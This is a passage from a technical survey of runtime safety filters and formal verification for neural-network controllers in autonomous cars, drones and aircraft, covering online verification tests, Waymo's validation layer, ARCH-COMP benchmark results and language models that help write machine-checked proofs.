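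Lin and colleagues also compared the rover's worst-case analysis with sampling. They simulated 10,000 runs of a conventional controller from each state on the grid, with random errors. The simulations missed many states from which the worst errors would cause a collision. The estimates had settled after a tenth of the runs, so more samples would probably have helped little. Random errors tend to cancel out, while the opponent's errors can all push the rover the same way. Whether such a worst case is realistic depends on the sensor. Glare lasting several seconds can bias every image in the same direction, as the shiny walls did with the racing car's lidar.

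All the physical tests described here took place indoors, in a corridor, on a rail or in a cage. These settings kept the bounds narrow because the walls met at right angles, a motion-capture system tracked the drone and the only wind came from a fan. A delivery drone outdoors would need wider bounds on wind, payload, battery voltage and position error, and its engineers would have to recheck them as the motors and propellers wore. Using only recordings from calm days would make the proof easier, but the proof would then not apply on windy days.

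## Checking actions while the robot runs

Engineers can also check each action before the robot carries it out, without verifying the network itself. The check covers only the robot's current situation, so engineers don't have to verify a whole set of initial states in advance, and the network can have any size or architecture. Engineers call the component that does this a monitor, a shield or a safety filter.

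### Propose, check, fall back

A complex controller, which may be a large neural network, proposes a command or a short trajectory. A monitor uses a model of the robot and its surroundings to predict where the proposal would lead. If the predicted states are unsafe, a simpler controller takes over and, for example, brakes. A safety proof then has to cover only the monitor and the simpler controller, which can be short conventional programs.

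Some filters switch controllers and others adjust the command, according to the review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A switching filter leaves the network in charge while a computed safety value stays above a small margin, and otherwise hands control to the fallback. An adjusting filter looks for the permitted command closest to the one the network proposed. It often uses a barrier function B, here with B at zero or above in safe states (the opposite sign to the earlier definition), and permits a command only if

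B(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) B(current state),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The robot can then use up at most a fraction γ of its remaining margin in one step.

Suppose a slow robot has to stay at least half a metre from a wall and receives ten commands a second. Its margin is B = d − 0.5, where d is its distance from the wall in metres. With γ = 0.1, it may use up to a tenth of that margin before the next command. At 2.5 metres from the wall, the margin is 2 metres, so the robot may move up to 0.2 metres closer in the next tenth of a second, which limits its speed towards the wall to 2 metres per second. If the network outputs 3 metres per second, the filter reduces it to 2, but it leaves an output of 1 unchanged. At 1 metre from the wall, the limit is 0.5 metres per second.

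This B works only for a robot that can change speed almost instantly. For a car, B also has to account for stopping distance, and a badly chosen B can leave the filter with no permitted command when another car cuts in.

### Always holding a safe manoeuvre

A car can be well clear of every obstacle and still be going too fast to stop. Online verification therefore accepts a new plan only if the plan comes with a manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe state. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, sketch the proof by induction:

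1. The car starts at rest, and its safe manoeuvre is to stay there.
2. Suppose the car is following a plan that ends in a verified manoeuvre, and the planner proposes a new plan. If the monitor can verify the new plan together with a manoeuvre of its own, the car adopts both.
3. If the monitor can't do so, the car keeps the old plan and carries out its manoeuvre when the time comes. The monitor has already checked that manoeuvre against every movement it allows for other road users.

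In both cases the car still has a safe manoeuvre, so the argument applies again in the next cycle. The guarantee therefore has no time limit, even though each check looks only a few seconds ahead. A taxi could stay covered for a whole ride by repeating the check every cycle.

### Online verification on a BMW

Althoff and Dolan demonstrated an early version in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University (*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, 2014). Pek and Althoff made the method fast enough for dense traffic and tested it on a BMW 7 Series. Their software computes everywhere that other road users could legally reach. It then finds the last moment at which the car could leave its intended trajectory and still avoid those places. It plans a manoeuvre starting at that moment and ending in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as stopped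 in a suitable place.

Starting the manoeuvre as late as possible reduces the number of interventions, and the car can start even later if it is allowed to swerve. With the paper's limits, a car travelling at 13.9 metres per second (50 kilometres per hour) needs about 28 metres to brake for a stationary obstacle. The paper's formula for changing lanes gives a distance of only about 17 metres for swerving around it.

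Pek and Althoff kept machine learning out of the fallback planner because they wanted people to be able to audit it and wanted it to always meet its deadline. The planner works out the motion along the road first, then the motion across it, which splits a hard optimisation problem into two easy ones. On average, prediction took 20 milliseconds and planning took 16.

They made 127 test drives. In one, a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and swung from side to side accelerated the car to about 10 metres per second towards a foam dummy vehicle, and the safety layer stopped the car directly in front of it. In another, a simulated car cut in about 45 metres ahead and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. The BMW stayed safe in all 127 drives, but the other moving cars existed only in its software, and the pedestrian was a foam figure with simulated movements.

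The researchers tested the method on traffic recorded in Munich because tests among several real road users would have been too dangerous. *The accident preventers* (2020), the Technical University of Munich's account of the resulting study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describes software that looks three to six seconds ahead. Pek's *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020) reports that the layer kept the car safe in these recordings even with a planner that ignored all other traffic. With this planner, the car braked at up to 6 metres per second squared in a left turn across oncoming cars, but it waited at the junction for less than 2 seconds.

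To find out how often the layer would intervene in ordinary driving, the researchers recorded a human driver on a 17-kilometre route near Munich in afternoon traffic. They treated the driver's current steering and acceleration as the intended plan and ran the checks afterwards. Of the four drives, the table shows the one with the most rejections.

| Result of the check | Number |
|---|---|
| Verified | 6,056 |
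| Rejected with good reason: driver too close to the car ahead | 26 |
| Rejected with good reason: uncertain measurements | 18 |
| Rejected with good reason: pedestrian stepped into the road | 3 |
| Rejected needlessly: right-of-way rules missing from the software | 33 |
| Rejected needlessly: optimisation solver failed | 14 |
| Rejected needlessly: another vehicle left the mapped road | 7 |

The 101 rejections are 1.64% of the checks and add up to about 21 seconds of a 21-minute drive. The longest needless intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. These figures are encouraging, and better software could remove most of the needless rejections. However, the plans checked were a human driver's, and a learned planner's might be rejected more or less often.

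Pek also found no cases where the layer accepted an unsafe situation. This result follows from how the specification defines "safe", so it isn't independent evidence that the specification is right.

### Where the induction can fail

The argument holds only if other road users stay within the movements the monitor allows for them. Pek and Althoff allow only legal movements, because a prediction that included every physically possible movement would soon cover the whole road. If a collision still happens, they can show that someone else broke the rules. Like Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, this is a promise that the vehicle will not cause a crash.

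Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, relax the assumption by dropping a rule for any road user who breaks it. But the car's stored manoeuvre relied on that rule, so there may be no safe manoeuvre left by the time someone breaks it. In one of the Munich recordings, a man looking at his phone suddenly crosses the road. The layer slowed the car in time because the researchers had removed the rule against crossing for him before he stepped out. In service, another component would have to decide which pedestrians to remove the rule for.

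The monitor also needs the position of everyone nearby. Pek and Althoff assume that the sensors detect each obstacle as soon as it comes into view. For the recorded drives, they placed imaginary vehicles at the edge of the sensors' range, which accounts for traffic too far away to detect but not for a pedestrian in plain view whom the perception network misses. The planner and the monitor would both treat that pedestrian's position as empty, so the monitor may verify a manoeuvre that goes straight through it.

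The car must also be able to carry out the manoeuvre. Engineers can allow for small errors by treating obstacles as larger than they are, but *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* points out that a shield is only as reliable as its model. If neither the network nor the shield accounts for ice, the car may accept a plan with a braking manoeuvre that it cannot perform on an icy road.

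A computer failure is easier to handle. Pek and colleagues store the last verified manoeuvre in a separate, redundant memory, so the car can still carry it out if the planning software crashes. Their prototype modules have only a few thousand lines of code each, so it is realistic to prove that the code meets its specification. Developers can then change the planner without a new proof.

### What has followed

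Later work applies the same kind of check to other planners. *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) combines the check with networks that learn by trial and error, so that the vehicle carries out only verified actions. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) builds it into a system that chooses among several driving behaviours, each of which must supply a fail-safe trajectory along with its plan.

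The planner can even be a large language model. In *SanDRA*, Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) give the model a written description of the traffic and ask it to rank pairs of actions, such as braking and staying in the lane. Their software translates each pair into temporal logic, adds traffic rules and computes the states the car could reach while obeying both. It accepts the first pair for which the set of reachable states never becomes empty, and uses a fail-safe trajectory if no pair qualifies.

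Because the set is an over-approximation, it can contain states even when the car has no drivable trajectory. The test is therefore not a complete proof, and a planner still has to find a trajectory. The researchers tested the system in simulation and stress that the guarantee depends on how accurately the system predicts other traffic.

*Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Gould, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes reachable sets while the robot plans, using fast interval bounds and without heavy computation beforehand. In a racing simulation, the method reduced safety violations by more than 99%, and a model racing car completed its hardware tests without crashing.

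### Waymo's validation layer

The separate software layer that checks the trajectories of Waymo's taxis has a similar role. Waymo calls it a validation layer in a December 2025 post and describes it as "independent" and "AI-based" in an August 2026 post. The layer compares every proposed trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques that include reinforcement learning. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer is meant to act as a "hard backstop".

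These checks aren't verification in the mathematical sense, which would require a proof that no trajectory that passes them can lead to a collision, under stated assumptions about the car and everyone around it. Waymo publishes neither the assumptions nor such a proof. Some of the checks could be exact, since checking whether a planned turn would exceed a given limit on tyre grip takes only arithmetic. But the risk of a collision depends on what other people will do, and a learned component that estimates it can be wrong. The posts also don't cover what the car does after a trajectory is rejected, how often that happens, or whether the car always has a verified manoeuvre ready.

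*SafetyNet* (2021) describes a similar design in more detail. Its fallback layer checks a learned trajectory for excessive acceleration or steering, illegal moves, and collisions with the predicted positions of other road users. If the trajectory fails, the layer generates alternatives that follow the lane and picks the feasible one most similar to the original. This layer should reject fewer plans than Pek and Althoff's method, which checks against every legal movement of other road users. However, a driver who makes a legal move that the layer didn't predict can still cause a crash.

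Waymo's layer may also be less independent than its name suggests. According to the December post, the part of the model that generates trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation". Shared inputs can make a checker much less effective. In an invented example, a planner proposes a dangerous trajectory once in a million decisions, and the checker misses one dangerous trajectory in a hundred. If their errors are independent, a dangerous trajectory gets through once in 100 million decisions. But if half of the planner's errors come from missing an object that the checker also misses, one gets through about once in 2 million, so the checker only halves the risk.

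### Aircraft that avoid the ground

Aircraft have used automatic fallbacks for years, although these usually supervise a human pilot. The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in 2014, mainly to save pilots who lose consciousness or become disoriented. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 g, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

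By a rough calculation, the system could wait until an aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second was about 240 metres above flat ground, plus a margin for errors. The aircraft loses 100 metres of height every second, so it would lose 100 metres if rolling upright took a second. A 5 g pull-up would then curve its path with a radius of about 1,000 metres, and it would lose another 140 metres before levelling out.

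Several features of the problem made this feasible. The ground doesn't move, so the system doesn't have to predict anyone else's behaviour. It gets its position from the navigation system and its obstacles from a map, so it doesn't have to recognise anything in an image. One manoeuvre works almost everywhere, and engineers know very well how the aircraft performs it. The designers also ranked "do no harm" first and "do not impede" second, ahead of avoiding collisions. Pilots would have switched off a system that often interrupted low flying.

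Collision avoidance between aircraft is harder because the other aircraft can manoeuvre, but designers have kept that problem small as well. Airliners have carried TCAS for decades, and its successor is ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. The standards body RTCA published requirements for the airliner version in 2018. The other aircraft's transponder reports its altitude, so no camera has to find it, and the system issues only instructions to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. Its designers compute this advice in advance and store it in a table, rather than in networks like those that Bak and Tran found unsafe.

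A street has few of these advantages. The obstacles move, they often don't transmit their positions, and the right manoeuvre depends on who is nearby.

### When the fallback does harm

Many designs treat a stationary vehicle as safe. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), which describes a supervisor for a racing car's planner, assumes that every emergency trajectory ends safely at zero speed. This is a strong assumption on a track with other cars. On public roads, a stopped car can block a junction or an ambulance. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights, and some Waymo cars stopped and held up traffic. Waymo attributed the delays to a backlog of requests to its remote staff.

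Moving out of the way can be much worse than stopping in place. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car began its programmed response of pulling over and dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise recalled its 950 cars and changed the software, because the car should have stayed where it was.

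The response would have been sensible after many minor collisions, but it was dangerous here because the car's sensors and software had not determined that a person was underneath it. A safe fallback therefore depends on perception even after the car has stopped. A fixed-wing delivery drone can't stop in the air, so it needs somewhere to land or a parachute.

### What caution costs

The further ahead a monitor has to predict, the more plans it rejects. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) sets the prediction horizon to the time the car needs to reach a safe state, so gentler braking requires a longer prediction. Braking to a stop from 13.9 metres per second takes 3.5 seconds at 4 metres per second squared, the compromise used in that paper, and 7 seconds at half that rate. If another car's acceleration could be 2 metres per second squared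 higher or lower than expected, that car could be 12 metres from its expected position after 3.5 seconds and 49 metres after 7. Gentler emergency braking therefore leaves the monitored car much less road to plan on.

If the monitor is designed to expect the worst possible behavior from everyone nearby, it may reject every plan that involves moving, which researchers call the frozen robot problem. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* describes a less obvious problem, which is that a network may never learn to avoid its mistakes if a filter corrects them during training.

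Passengers don't necessarily dislike the interventions. Pek had 31 people try an adaptive cruise control in a driving simulator, with and without the safety layer. They felt significantly safer with the layer in four of five scenarios and significantly more comfortable in three. However, the version with the layer also used information about cars cutting in, which the ordinary version ignored, so the layer may not account for all of the difference.

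### A learned barrier for a quadrotor

A more accurate barrier function would let a filter intervene less, and engineers can train a neural network to act as one. In *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, Bhave and Khound (2026) trained such a network for a simulated quadrotor with twelve states. Their network describes the drone's state relative to a single obstacle. The filter applies it to each obstacle in turn, so the network works on a new map without retraining.

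Bhave and Khound checked the barrier condition for roll and pitch angles of up to 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), rotation rates of up to 1.5 radians per second about each axis, and horizontal and vertical speeds of up to 2 metres per second. The obstacles were stationary spheres, at most 5 metres away horizontally and 3 metres vertically. Near the edge of the safe region, the condition held in 99.98% of sampled states, and in 99.1% of those in which the drone wasn't rotating. This statistical check doesn't prove that the condition holds over the whole domain. The theory also assumes that commands change continuously, but the simulated drone holds each one for 0.05 seconds.

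To make up for these gaps, the filter also simulates each command before the drone carries it out. The more thorough version of this check adds 1.3 seconds of braking to the simulation. With it, none of 576 flights that started from rest hit an obstacle, compared with five without it. If the flights were independent, the rule of three would put the collision rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence, but groups of 12 flights shared a map, so the evidence is somewhat weaker.

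The researchers also started the drone 0.6 to 2.5 metres from an obstacle, already flying towards it. In the next table, "accepted" means the barrier classified such a fast start as safe.

| Filter | Collisions in 288 flights from rest on new maps | Fast starts accepted, of 288 | Collisions among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned barrier with braking check | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| Hand-designed barrier, cautious setting, with braking check | 0 | 27 | 0 |
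| Hand-designed barrier, permissive setting, with one-step check | 2 | 234 | 83 |
| Braking check alone | 10 | no barrier | no barrier |

With the learned barrier and the braking check, the drone collided in 183 of the 288 fast starts, and braking could not have prevented any of these collisions. The drone avoided a collision in all 103 starts where braking could prevent one, although the barrier had accepted only 48 of them. The learned barrier is therefore still cautious, but less so than the safe hand-designed one. When the drone started from rest, the hand-designed barrier was just as safe, and the drone reached the goal slightly more often with it, in 99.3% of flights compared with 97.2% with the learned barrier.

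Bhave and Khound checked their filter for speeds up to 2 metres per second, or about 7 kilometres per hour. Skydio's X10 can fly at about 70 kilometres per hour. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a drone braking equally hard from that speed would need nearly a hundred times as much room to stop. The filter would then have to consider obstacles much further away than the 5 metres they checked.

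## Is the field converging, or are its demonstrations toy-scale?

The next table shows differences other than speed between the systems that researchers have verified or tested and the machines in service.

| System | States | Time horizon | Sensor input | Surroundings | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control benchmark | 6 | 5 s | true distance and speeds | one car, braking in one way | closed-loop proof |
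| Quadrotor benchmark | 12 | 5 s | true state | empty, windless air | closed-loop proof |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | no limit | true state | none | Lyapunov certificate |
| Emergency braking | 2 | 11.9 s | generated image of 32 × 32 pixels, true speed | one stationary obstacle | closed-loop proof, cell by cell |
| Small racing car | 4 | 7 s | 21 lidar rays | corridor with one corner | closed-loop proof and physical runs |
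| Quadrotor in a cage | 12 | one short flight | motion capture | cage with a fan | statistical guarantee and physical flights |
| Zipline delivery drone | not published | minutes | satellite positioning, microphones | mostly empty air | over 2 million deliveries |
| Starship pavement robot | not published | a whole delivery | cameras, radar, ultrasound | pavements and road crossings | over 9 million deliveries |
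| Waymo taxi | not published | a whole ride | cameras, lidar, radar | city traffic in five areas | 271.3 million miles, simulation, safety case |

No row combines a proof with many states, real sensors and other road users. The operators don't publish proofs or say how many states their models have, so outsiders can't compare fielded systems with verified controllers on either measure.

Some researchers expect proofs to eventually cover fielded drones, delivery robots and automated vehicles. Others regard the systems verified so far as toy cases, and a third group expects useful results only from guarantees weaker than proof.

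### The case for convergence

An argument that the field is converging on deployable systems needs three premises:

1. Verification tools are improving.
2. Computing is getting cheaper.
3. The remaining obstacles are computational, so better tools and cheaper computing will remove them.

ARCH-COMP's organisers have come close to this view. In *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2022) wrote that the year's results "significantly outperform those of any previous year", and took this as a sign of continuous progress. The competition's record since then is a fair test of the first premise.

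| Year | Tools | Benchmarks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3 | 5 | first edition |
| 2022 | 4 | 10 | two new tools, three more benchmarks than in 2021 |
| 2025 | 5 | 12 | one new tool, same benchmarks as in 2024 |
| 2026 | 4 | 12 | one tool fewer, same benchmarks again |

*ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (2019) lists NNV, Sherlock and Verisig as the tools in the competition's first edition. None of them entered in 2026. The competition grew quickly for five years, but its benchmarks have not changed since 2024.

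Better methods, new entrants and faster machines could all have contributed to the improvement in 2022, since two of the four tools, CORA and POLAR, were new and each team ran its tool on its own computer. Later comparisons are easier to interpret because all the tools now run on one server. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) reported results comparable to the previous year's, with slightly faster times for CORA and NNV on some benchmarks. A year later, Sasaki and colleagues found the verdicts of the four returning tools "essentially unchanged".

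The main change in 2026 was that JuliaReach got faster. Its time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14, and for one version of the cart on a spring from 232 seconds to 66. Its developers had rewritten the code partly because changes to the Julia compiler had slowed the old version, so some of the gain may only make up for lost speed.

The tools can improve without the verdicts changing, because the competition has few instances left to decide. In 2026, at least one tool reached a verdict on 21 of the 23 instances in the 12 benchmarks, leaving only spacecraft docking and the full CartPole problem. Outside the competition, researchers finished the grey version of the emergency braking case, which had been partly open in 2024, so the tools are still improving, although the competition's results no longer measure by how much.

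### What cheaper computing can buy

Cheaper computing will only slowly extend many methods to systems with more states, because the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of states. Suppose the price of computation halves every two years. On a fixed budget, a tool that splits its initial set could then halve it along one more axis every two years. A method that divides each axis into 100 parts could add one state variable about every 13 years.

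Better methods can cut computing costs much more than falling hardware prices do. On the quadrotor benchmark, CORA was about 100 times as fast as CROWN-Reach on the same server. At the assumed rate, prices would have to fall for 13 years to save as much.

The third premise is the weak one. A faster computer would help with a junction full of cars, where part of the difficulty is the number of states. But it would not have revealed that shiny walls deflect lidar, and it can't determine whether a pedestrian is waiting to cross. The case for convergence is therefore much better for a drone's flight controller than for a taxi, because engineers know the physics of drone flight well. Even for the drone, the case would look weak if the organisers adopted harder benchmarks and the verdicts then stayed the same for several years.

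### Proofs written by AI

Large language models could speed up the search for proofs. A theorem prover accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so a language model that reasons badly wastes time but cannot get a false theorem accepted.

In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026), Kabra, Laurent and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5, no longer a leading model, to KeYmaera X, the prover that Prebet and colleagues used for their highway theorem. GPT-5 analyses the problem and proposes a proof script. KeYmaera X runs the script and reports where it fails. GPT-5 then summarises the results so far, and the cycle repeats.

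The system proved all five test problems, each within eight attempts and a budget of 24 dollars. KeYmaera X's own automation proved none of them. When the researchers gave the language model the full list of failed attempts instead of a summary, it proved only two. One problem, about a nuclear power plant's cooling system, had reportedly taken a human expert three days. The system proved it in its first group of parallel attempts, which took 47 minutes and cost about 7 dollars.

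Another problem shows how such a proof can avoid a time limit. A forest department has to keep the numbers of prey x and predators y above set minimums forever. It can only add animals, and it doesn't know when it will next have the money to do so. Between additions, the populations change at the rates

ẋ = ax − bxy and ẏ = dxy − gy,

where a, b, d and g are positive constants. If x = g/d and y = a/b, both rates are zero, and the populations stay constant for as long as nobody intervenes. In the language model's proof, the department adds exactly enough animals to reach these numbers. This works if neither population starts above its constant level and both levels are at or above the minimums.

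The theorem holds for all such constants and for any length of time. Kabra and colleagues contrast it with a 2025 reachability benchmark that used the same kind of equations but covered only 3.64 time units. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the department can move the populations to a point where they stay constant.

None of the five problems includes a neural network, and people wrote all the equations. For four of them, with a budget of $10 each, the system also derived a control envelope, a formula for the set of actions that keep a machine safe. A run-time check can use such a formula to test the commands of any network, however large. AI-written proofs may therefore help fielded robots sooner by verifying the check than by verifying the network.

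### Certificates written by AI

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, use language models to look for Lyapunov and barrier functions. In one of their examples, a system has two state variables, x₁ and x₂. It starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a circle of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The language model proposed a formula for the controller and the barrier

W = 1 − x₁² − x₂²,

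which is positive inside the unit circle and negative throughout the unsafe region. The system can't leave the unit circle if W is always increasing at its edge.

Automatic solvers quickly confirmed the other conditions, but the only one suited to this condition, which contains a cosine, timed out after 30 seconds. The language model then attempted a proof in Lean, a proof assistant. The first two attempts failed because of a wrong name and a mismatched argument. The third succeeded by showing that W increases at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the edge.

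LLM2Cert verified 81 of 105 benchmark problems. It verified 57 with solvers alone and 60 with Lean alone. Solvers are much faster on polynomial equations, while Lean is more useful when the equations contain functions such as sines and cosines. The success rate was lower on new problems with more state variables, where the system verified 8 of 14.

Machine-checked proofs can also expose weaknesses in earlier results. Five older tools verified 19 of the 51 problems they could attempt under their own conditions, some of which allow a small numerical tolerance or leave out a region around the target state. When LLM2Cert required the exact conditions, only 11 of the 19 certificates passed. LLM2Cert verified 40 of the same 51 problems under those conditions.

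Much of the groundwork is recent. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) presents what its authors believe is the first formal version of stability theory in Lean, although other provers already had one. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) guards against bugs in reachability tools. A separate program turns a reachability certificate into a proof that KeYmaera X can check, so nobody has to trust the program itself. The test problems include a four-state pair of coupled oscillators and a seven-state system over 20 units of time.

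Proof search doesn't supply a model of the sensors. LLM2Cert starts from given equations of motion and assumes the controller receives the exact state. Its controllers are short formulas, so its results don't show that the same method can verify a trained network. Lean could check a theorem about a camera as rigorously as one about a pendulum, but someone would first have to define which images the camera can produce. A language model might help write that definition, but only measurements from the real camera could show whether it was right.

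### The toy-scale case

Those who doubt that the demonstrations are leading to deployable systems can point out that every demonstration is small in several respects at once, that the networks in robots are growing faster than those that tools can verify, and that the models leave out what causes real failures.

Researchers in the field say much of this themselves. Manganaris and colleagues write that methods that propagate sets, as all four competition tools do, have mostly succeeded only in "small, simulated robotic domains". In 2022, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues called the leading methods "incapable of dealing with the complexity and scale of networks used in practice". Four years later, Sasaki and colleagues were milder but still reported that unsolved problems keep these methods from very large networks. They also asked for benchmarks with larger networks, richer physics or harder specifications.

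It matters that the demonstrations are small in several respects, because scaling up in each respect multiplies the computation required. Going from the emergency braking case's two states to the racing car's four, with 100 divisions on each new axis, would multiply the work by 10,000.

The evidence about growth is less complete. The 2022 competition already included a 500-neuron controller for a simple car model, and the docking controller in the 2026 competition has 512 hidden neurons. OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters, and Grover and colleagues describe other large policies that run on robots, including Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device, which controls two arms without a network connection. Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas uses a large model that combines diffusion with a transformer, and current verifiers handle both poorly.

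These figures are sizes, not growth rates. Memory, heat and battery life limit how large a model a robot can run. NanoVLA, for instance, leaves reasoning to a large model and uses a lightweight one for faster control. But the lightweight model takes camera images as input, so its small size would remove only part of the difficulty of verifying it.

The point about real failures is stronger, because none of the 12 competition benchmarks includes anything like the shiny walls that gave the racing car false lidar readings, the collision that Cruise's software misclassified or the power cut that stopped some of Waymo's cars.

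However, some failures come from the network itself. Bak and Tran found encounters in which the ACAS Xu networks turned an aircraft back into danger, even with perfect sensors. Prebet and colleagues found thousands of avoidable crashes involving a simulated car that had passed 1,000 test runs. Simple models were enough to reveal these faults, which engineers would want to know about before adding a camera.

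A proof about the unmodified controller of a commercially sold robot would be strong evidence against the view that the field's demonstrations are toy-scale, especially if the proof's assumptions about sensors and physics then held in real use. A proof for a larger simulated benchmark would be weaker evidence.

### Whether benchmarks are small by choice

One reply is that the competition's problems are small because they exist to compare tools. Sasaki and colleagues say they reused the benchmarks because several remained open and because a stable set lets them track progress from year to year. Participants also have to agree on the problems, and a problem that only one tool could attempt would be useless for comparison. The benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to how large a system tools can analyse. Shen and Chou, for example, report evaluations with up to 72 dimensions.

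This only partly explains why the problems are so small. LLM2Cert argues that existing collections are "implicitly designed around the limits of the solvers used to verify them". It gathered 233 problems from earlier work on certificates and removed duplicates, close variants and unsuitable cases, which left only 7 of the 29 problems with five or more states. The two unsolved problems in the competition have only four states each, so the tools still fail on some small problems.

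Harder benchmarks would also need clearer specifications. The competition's specifications are currently written in plain text, which leaves room for confusion. For the benchmark with a rotating body, the results table in the 2026 report marks the claim as falsified by immrax, but the report's text says that immrax verified it. Sasaki and colleagues suggest a standard file format like the one for open-loop problems. A standard format would make it easier for new tools to enter, and perhaps for companies to submit their own controllers.

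### Proving one component at a time

Another reply is that engineers can verify a taxi or drone one component at a time instead of in a single proof. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the report of a workshop whose participants included one of the competition's organisers, describes this modular approach. For each component, engineers state what it assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. They verify each component with whichever method suits it, then check that the guarantees of some components satisfy the assumptions of the others.

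The workshop report also notes that most autonomous systems in service operate under tight restrictions. A robot that maintains a solar farm, for instance, works inside a fence and has little contact with people. The report describes many such restrictions as sensible engineering choices because they make a system safe enough to deploy and certify. The restrictions also make it easier to state a component's assumptions and check that they hold.

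For a drone, one component might be the network that keeps it level and at the right altitude. Engineers could verify that network for a stated range of wind and position error, and use ordinary software to plan a route around buildings. Today's tools can nearly verify such a component, but its engineers would have to measure the wind and position errors in service.

The approach is harder to apply to a component whose inputs depend on perception. As with a perception contract, the proof covers only the trips on which the estimates stay within their bound. If they stay within it on 99.9% of trips, the proof would not cover about ten trips a day for a fleet that makes 10,000.

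The workshop participants leave open how to combine the results of different methods into one level of confidence, and how to make sure that the methods all check the same property. They also want new specification languages for perception, perhaps based on scene graphs, which describe the objects in view and how they relate to each other. A modular argument can reduce how much must be proved, but it still needs a reliable statement of what perception provides.

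### Trading strong guarantees for scale

Manganaris and colleagues instead expect progress to come from accepting somewhat weaker guarantees than today's in return for faster computation, fewer assumptions about the surroundings and support for much more complex systems. They think the most promising methods use sampling, approximate dynamic programming or neural networks that approximate verification results.

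Standard Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes values on a grid that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Researchers have instead trained networks to approximate those values. Some networks learn from simulated experience and need no equations of motion. Others are penalised during training wherever they violate the equation that the exact values satisfy. Both approaches avoid the full grid, but the network can be wrong in states that training didn't cover, so the region it labels safe is an estimate.

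Manganaris and colleagues also expect learned, probabilistic models of the surroundings to work well with monitors that run alongside the robot. These monitors can detect unfamiliar situations or likely failures, and researchers have already used them on physical robots with one and two arms. The resulting probabilistic guarantees may hold only briefly, but Manganaris and colleagues consider them the most feasible option for long tasks in realistic, uncertain surroundings.

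The cage flights only partly support this view. One policy with a statistical guarantee did better than the certified linear controller, but another that passed the same kind of sampling test crashed. A statistical guarantee is weaker than a certificate, but it still depends on the model of the drone.

How strong a guarantee must be depends on what happens when the controller fails. For a delivery robot, a 1% failure rate might be acceptable if each failure meant waiting on the pavement for remote help, but not if it meant stopping in front of a car. An overall failure rate is therefore of little use unless engineers separate harmless failures from dangerous ones.

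LLM2Cert instead keeps the exact conditions and uses AI to do the extra work of proving them. If language models could prove exact results about trained controllers with dozens of states, engineers would have less reason to accept approximate results for a robot's controller. They would also have less reason to rely on weaker guarantees if fleets failed more often than their statistical bounds allowed. Engineers have much less choice for perception, where the evidence comes from samples in any case.
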